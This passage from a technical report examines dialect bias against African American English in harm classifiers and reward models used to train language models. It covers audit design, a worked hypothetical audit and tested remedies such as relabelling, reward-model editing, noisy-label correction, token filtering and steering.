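A second judge can score far more outputs than people can, which helps find rare problems. It should come from a different developer and have different training data, and the team should run the same dialect tests on it. Since both judges can miss the same problems, people still need to rate a sample and read some of the replies.

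Before it sees any results, the team should decide what would make it reject the judge. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a judge may find reasons to accept whatever gap it discovers.

Each limit should apply to the whole confidence interval, for example by requiring the interval for a gap to stay below five points. Testing fewer texts then makes passing harder, because a small sample widens the interval. If the rule is only that a gap must not be statistically significant, a team can pass by testing very few texts.

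### A worked audit

Suppose a team wants to use a harm classifier as a reward judge, with β = 0.1. It expects the judge to flag about 6% of harmless mainstream texts and wants to be able to detect a rate of 10% for AAE. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

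harmless texts in each dialect. For 6% and 10%, this is 7.85 × 0.1464 / 0.0016, or about 720. Detecting a difference between 6% and 8% would take about 2,550.

The team labels random texts until it has 750 harmless ones in each dialect. Harmful texts are harder to find, so the team collects only 250 per dialect from abuse reports that didn't involve the judge.

| | AAE | Mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
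| Harmless texts flagged | 75 of 750: 10.0% (8.1% to 12.4%) | 45 of 750: 6.0% (4.5% to 7.9%) |
| Harmful texts missed | 80 of 250: 32.0% (26.5% to 38.0%) | 70 of 250: 28.0% (22.8% to 33.9%) |

Next, AAE speakers write mainstream versions of 400 harmless AAE texts. The judge flags 40 of the AAE versions (10%) and 26 of the mainstream ones (6.5%). It flags only the AAE version in 22 pairs and only the mainstream version in 8. If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. When matched typos are added to the mainstream versions, the judge flags 28 of them (7%). Dialect therefore raises the flag rate by 3.5 percentage points and typos raise it by 0.5, so the bias gap is 3 points.

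The AAE versions also score 0.05 higher for harm on average. Without the judge, the small model replies in AAE to 80% of the prompts that ask for it. If every AAE reply loses 0.05 in reward, the KL formula predicts that this share will fall to 71%.

The team then tries best-of-*n* selection. With 16 drafts, the share of requested AAE replies falls from 80% to 70%, and the share of replies to risky prompts that people rate as harmful falls from 4% to 1.6%. With 64 drafts, the AAE share falls to 61%, but the harmful share stays at 1.6%.

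Finally, the team trains the two copies of the small model and checks 500 replies from each for dialect and another 1,000 from each for harm. The copy trained with the judge gives the requested AAE reply 58% of the time, below the predicted 71%. This may be because the judge is more biased on the model's own writing than on texts people wrote.

In the table, a result passes if its whole confidence interval meets the limit, fails if none of the interval does, and is otherwise unclear.

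| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result, in percentage points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra over-flagging of AAE | Below 5 | 4.0 (1.3 to 6.7) | Unclear |
| Extra missed harm in AAE | Below 10 | 4.0 (−4.0 to 12.0) | Unclear |
| Fall in requested AAE replies | Below 5 | 22 (16 to 28) | Fail |
| Fall in harm, as rated by people | Above 0 | 2.5 (1.1 to 3.9) | Pass |

The judge reduces harmful replies from 4% to 1.5%, but the team rejects it in its current form because the model now refuses or ignores more than two in five requests for AAE. Two results are unclear because the samples were too small. If the measured rates stayed the same, the team would need about 5,700 harmless and 450 harmful texts in each dialect to bring both intervals within their limits.

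## Can a biased judge be corrected, or its effects limited?

A judge's bias and its effects can be partly reduced. Relabelling the training data made one classifier less biased against African American English (AAE), but nobody appears to have trained a language model with the repaired classifier to see whether dialect coverage improved. Most newer repairs target other problems, such as a preference for long answers, and their developers haven't tested them on dialect. The table lists the remedies roughly in the order a team could apply them.

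| Remedy | Improvement in the judge | Improvement in the language model | Tested on AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated debiasing of the classifier | Little for dialect | Not tested | Yes |
| Relabelling | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Identity recognition as a side task | More accurate; effect on bias not measured | Less toxic, but perhaps for other reasons | No |
| Removing a bias from a finished reward model | Yes, for simple biases | Only when picking among drafts | No |
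| Correcting noisy labels with a few clean ones | Yes | Yes, on safety tests | No |
| Filtering or masking parts of documents | Judge unchanged | Yes, for medical knowledge and toxic text | No |
| Keeping toxic text and steering later | Judge unchanged | Yes | No |
| Steering the language model towards AAE | Judge unchanged | Yes | Yes |

### Debiasing without new labels

The easiest fix is to keep the existing labels and change how the classifier learns from them. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using the 100,000-tweet set described earlier with the spam removed.

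One method trains the classifier to predict the label jointly with a much simpler model whose only input is a tweet's estimated dialect. The simple model already accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, so the classifier gains little by learning it too. Researchers then discard the simple model. Other methods shrink the training set, either by dropping tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly or by keeping only the third that is hardest for the classifier to learn.

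The first column of figures below gives the false positive rate on AAE tweets. The other two show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity, so real differences in content could explain part of the gap.

| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged | African American users' tweets flagged |
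|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Without easily predicted tweets | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The model trained on the hardest third of the data flagged fewer harmless AAE tweets, but the gap between the two groups of users fell only from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The dialect-only model reduced the gap to 5.1 points, no better than a model trained on a random third of the data.

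These methods probably did so little because researchers developed them for tasks in which most labels are right but a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut. Here many of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that stops using dialect as a shortcut is still trained to reproduce labels that mark harmless AAE as toxic.

The first method had more effect on swearing. When the simple model took only swearwords as input, the false positive rate on tweets containing them fell from 65% to 44%. But F1 fell from 92 to 86, and false positives on tweets with neutral identity words rose from 10% to 14%.

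### Changing the labels

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into mainstream English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

The classifier trained on the new labels flagged a quarter fewer harmless AAE tweets, and the gap between African American and white users fell from 5.4 points to 3.7. Crudely correcting a minority of the labels reduced the bias more than any method that left the labels unchanged, which is good evidence that wrong labels cause much of the bias. F1 fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6, but some of that drop may be due to the same kind of mistake in the test labels, which causes some correct predictions to be scored as errors.

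The procedure is poorly suited to real systems. In one example, GPT-3 translated the "-a" spelling of the n-word as "guy", which removed the word whose offensiveness was in question. Three of the researchers checked 50 relabelled tweets and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. If that rate holds for the rest, about 150 of the new labels are doubtful. Zhou and colleagues warn against using such translations in practice, and recommend labellers who speak AAE and translation pairs written by people.

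### Teaching the reward to recognize identities

Faal and colleagues tried to reduce bias in the toxicity classifier they used as a reward for GPT-2. They trained the classifier on six tasks at once, using Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments. Two tasks were to detect toxicity and identify its type, and the other four were to recognize which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentioned. The idea seems to be that a classifier with a separate way to represent "this comment mentions Muslims" is less likely to treat the mention as a sign of abuse.

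The trained language model was given the openings of Wikipedia sentences about different groups and generated 20 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 20 was toxic, according to Perspective API, and also gives the model's perplexity.

| Prompts about | Toxic: before | Toxic: after | Perplexity: before | Perplexity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
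| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and the seven-point gap between African and European Americans disappeared. Perplexity fell for most ethnic groups but rose by a third for religion, so the method didn't work equally well for all subjects.

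It isn't clear whether the side tasks caused these results. Faal and colleagues didn't train a second language model against an ordinary toxicity classifier, which might have given the same results. They did compare the classifiers, and the side tasks raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.89. But they don't report false positive rates for comments about each group, so we don't know whether the bias they set out to reduce fell. Perspective's own bias could also have affected the toxicity scores.

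### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

A team that uses someone else's reward model may be unable to retrain it. Fein and colleagues remove known biases from finished reward models by editing their internal states. To correct a bias against hedged answers, for example, they proceed as follows:

1. They give the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in whether they begin with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
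2. They record the list of numbers, **h**, that represents each answer just before the model computes a score.
3. They subtract the average for the direct answers from the average for the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, **p**, that stands for hedging.
4. For every new answer, they replace **h** with **h** − (**p**·**h**)**p**, which removes whatever lies along that direction.

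If the score is a weighted sum, **w**·**h**, the edit changes it by −(**p**·**h**)(**w**·**p**). The correction is therefore larger for answers that hedge more, and it is zero if the reward model's score didn't depend on hedging.

The method worked for hedging and length, and for answer position in three of the five reward models. When the team used the length correction to choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed. The team didn't train a language model on the corrected scores.

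The method failed on sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user. The team couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. They suggest that fairness may be similarly hard to correct, but they didn't test this.

This method may or may not work for dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* steered language models towards AAE with directions of this kind. But Elle found that each reward model's dialect preference changed with the task, with mainstream questions scoring higher for algorithms and AAE questions for planning. Removing a single direction would tend to move all AAE scores the same way, so closing the gap for algorithms would widen the one for planning. A reward model with no information about dialect would also be less able to reward AAE when a user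 asks for it.

### Correcting noisy labels with a few clean ones

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking only a small part, 5% in its main experiments, and using that part to estimate how often the remaining labels are wrong.

Their method gives each reply two error rates: μ, the chance that a labeller marks it bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that a labeller marks it good if it is bad. A small network estimates both by matching the noisy examples to clean ones with similar content. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ is the ordinary loss for the label "good" and ℓ₀ the loss for "bad", the corrected losses are

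labelled good: ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

labelled bad: ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose labellers wrongly mark 30% of good AAE replies as bad and never make the opposite mistake. Then μ is 0.3 and ν is 0, so the corrected loss is (ℓ₁ − 0.3ℓ₀)/0.7 for a reply marked good and ℓ₀ for one marked bad. Good replies are marked good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, so their loss averages to ℓ₁ − 0.3ℓ₀ + 0.3ℓ₀ = ℓ₁, and the reward model learns, on average, as if every label were right.

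Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets after deliberately flipping some of the labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, an uncorrected reward model explained 65% of the variation in the true labels, and the corrected one explained 80%. A correction that used a single error rate for the whole dataset reached 69%. This is encouraging for correcting dialect bias, because those errors are concentrated in one kind of text.

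They also trained two language models against the reward models. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.67 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.52 to 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is the only reward repair here that was tested with a direct comparison in both the judge and the trained model. But these scores don't show whether the models became less likely to reject harmless text, and the artificial errors didn't involve dialect.

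Applying the method to AAE would require enough clean labels for replies in the dialect. If 1% of 100,000 replies were in AAE, a random 5% chosen for clean labelling would include only about 50 of them, so a team would do better to oversample the dialect. The people checking those labels would also have to understand AAE, because the method treats their answers as the truth. Finally, the correction becomes unstable when most of the original labels are wrong. If labellers misread 90% of good replies containing some phrase, the method gives each correct label ten times the weight, so a few chance mistakes can dominate the result.

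### Filtering smaller pieces of text

A team that can't correct its judge can still limit the damage from each error. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. The aim was to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving related knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering documents did.

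The result may not carry over to toxicity, because medical terms mostly appear in medical text, while the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. When the team randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold partly made up for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also removed more harmless text.

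Filtering tokens has the same drawback for a dialect as deleting flagged sentences. Both keep the rest of the document but remove the dialect constructions that the judge misclassifies as harmful.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested a less drastic method on toxic text. They left flagged sentences in the document for the model to read but didn't train it to predict them. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on about four billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The resulting model recognized toxicity better and wrote less toxic text than one trained on everything in the usual way.

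In a second experiment, the team trained models on facts about invented authors. With ordinary training, the model used an author's name in 34% of its answers and got 28% fully right. When the team masked the names, the model used them in only 4% of its answers but still got 21% fully right. By analogy, a model trained with masking might understand an over-flagged AAE construction reasonably well but almost never write it.

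Wang and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for predicting flagged sentences. This raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text from 17.1 with masking alone to 17.9. They applied the penalty only to sentences scoring above 0.99, and they note that it is more sensitive to false positives than masking. Masking is therefore safer when the judge is biased.

### Keeping toxic text and steering later

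Longpre and colleagues suggested a more radical option, which is to keep toxic text in the training data and discourage toxic output later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They expected a model trained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing anything else.

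They found the 30 parts of the network whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted that activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. The table gives Perspective's average toxicity score, from 0 to 100, on prompts from two datasets. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
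| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model before steering, but less toxic when both were weakly steered, at almost the same loss. The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model gave similar toxicity at similar loss. Strong steering of the 4chan model raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

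The benefit was similar with preference training. After DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the C4 model and 13.0 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. Raising the 4chan share beyond 10% to 15% brought no further improvement.

This weakens the case for aggressive filtering, and a team that filters less will also discard less harmless AAE. But Li and colleagues added text from an abusive forum, not the harmless dialect that filters remove by mistake, and they didn't test dialect. Steering will also suppress AAE if the examples used to find the "toxic" activity include mislabelled AAE. Xu and colleagues found that PPLM, which also adjusts a model's internal state, made GPT-2 worse at AAE. However, the team could switch steering off.

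A team can also steer a finished model towards AAE, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did. Steering improved the match between a tweet's dialect and the model's continuation about twice as much as the best of the alternatives (prompting, a change to decoding and light fine-tuning), and it largely preserved fluency in mainstream English. But it can only bring out what a model has already learned. Developers would also need to let users choose, because many AAE speakers prefer replies in mainstream English.

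### Does leniency let abuse through?

A judge that becomes more lenient towards AAE may miss more abuse written in it, and AAE speakers would probably be among the main victims. The worry is realistic, since Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service already caught less harm in prompts machine-translated into AAE than in the mainstream originals.

Whether a remedy that reduces false flags also lets more abuse through depends on how it works. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts in African American English (AAE) are abusive, and that a judge flags 80 of those and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. The team could raise the threshold for AAE so that the judge flags 60 abusive texts and 90 harmless ones. The judge would then flag 90 fewer harmless texts but miss 20 more abusive ones. If training on better labels made the judge more accurate at distinguishing abusive texts from harmless ones,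 it might still flag 80 abusive texts while flagging only 90 harmless ones.

Relabelling is meant to reduce false positives without making the judge miss more abuse, but Zhou and colleagues don't show that it did. They kept 88% of the "toxic" labels on tweets in African American English (AAE), so their classifier still had plenty of abuse in AAE to learn from. However, they report only false positives for AAE, not missed harm, and some of the label changes they disagreed with may have marked real abuse as harmless. A team that relabels its data should therefore audit the judge again.

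Being strict about dialect words also gives less protection than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers on insults with almost no swearing, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". All the classifiers did poorly, including those that most often flagged harmless AAE.

The harm from a lenient judge also depends on where a team uses it. If a pretraining filter lets some abuse through, later training can still make the model less likely to repeat it, as the DPO results with 4chan suggest. If the judge checks replies just before users see them, any abuse it misses reaches users. A pretraining filter can therefore be more lenient than a final check on replies, provided that the later training uses a judge that recognizes abuse in AAE.
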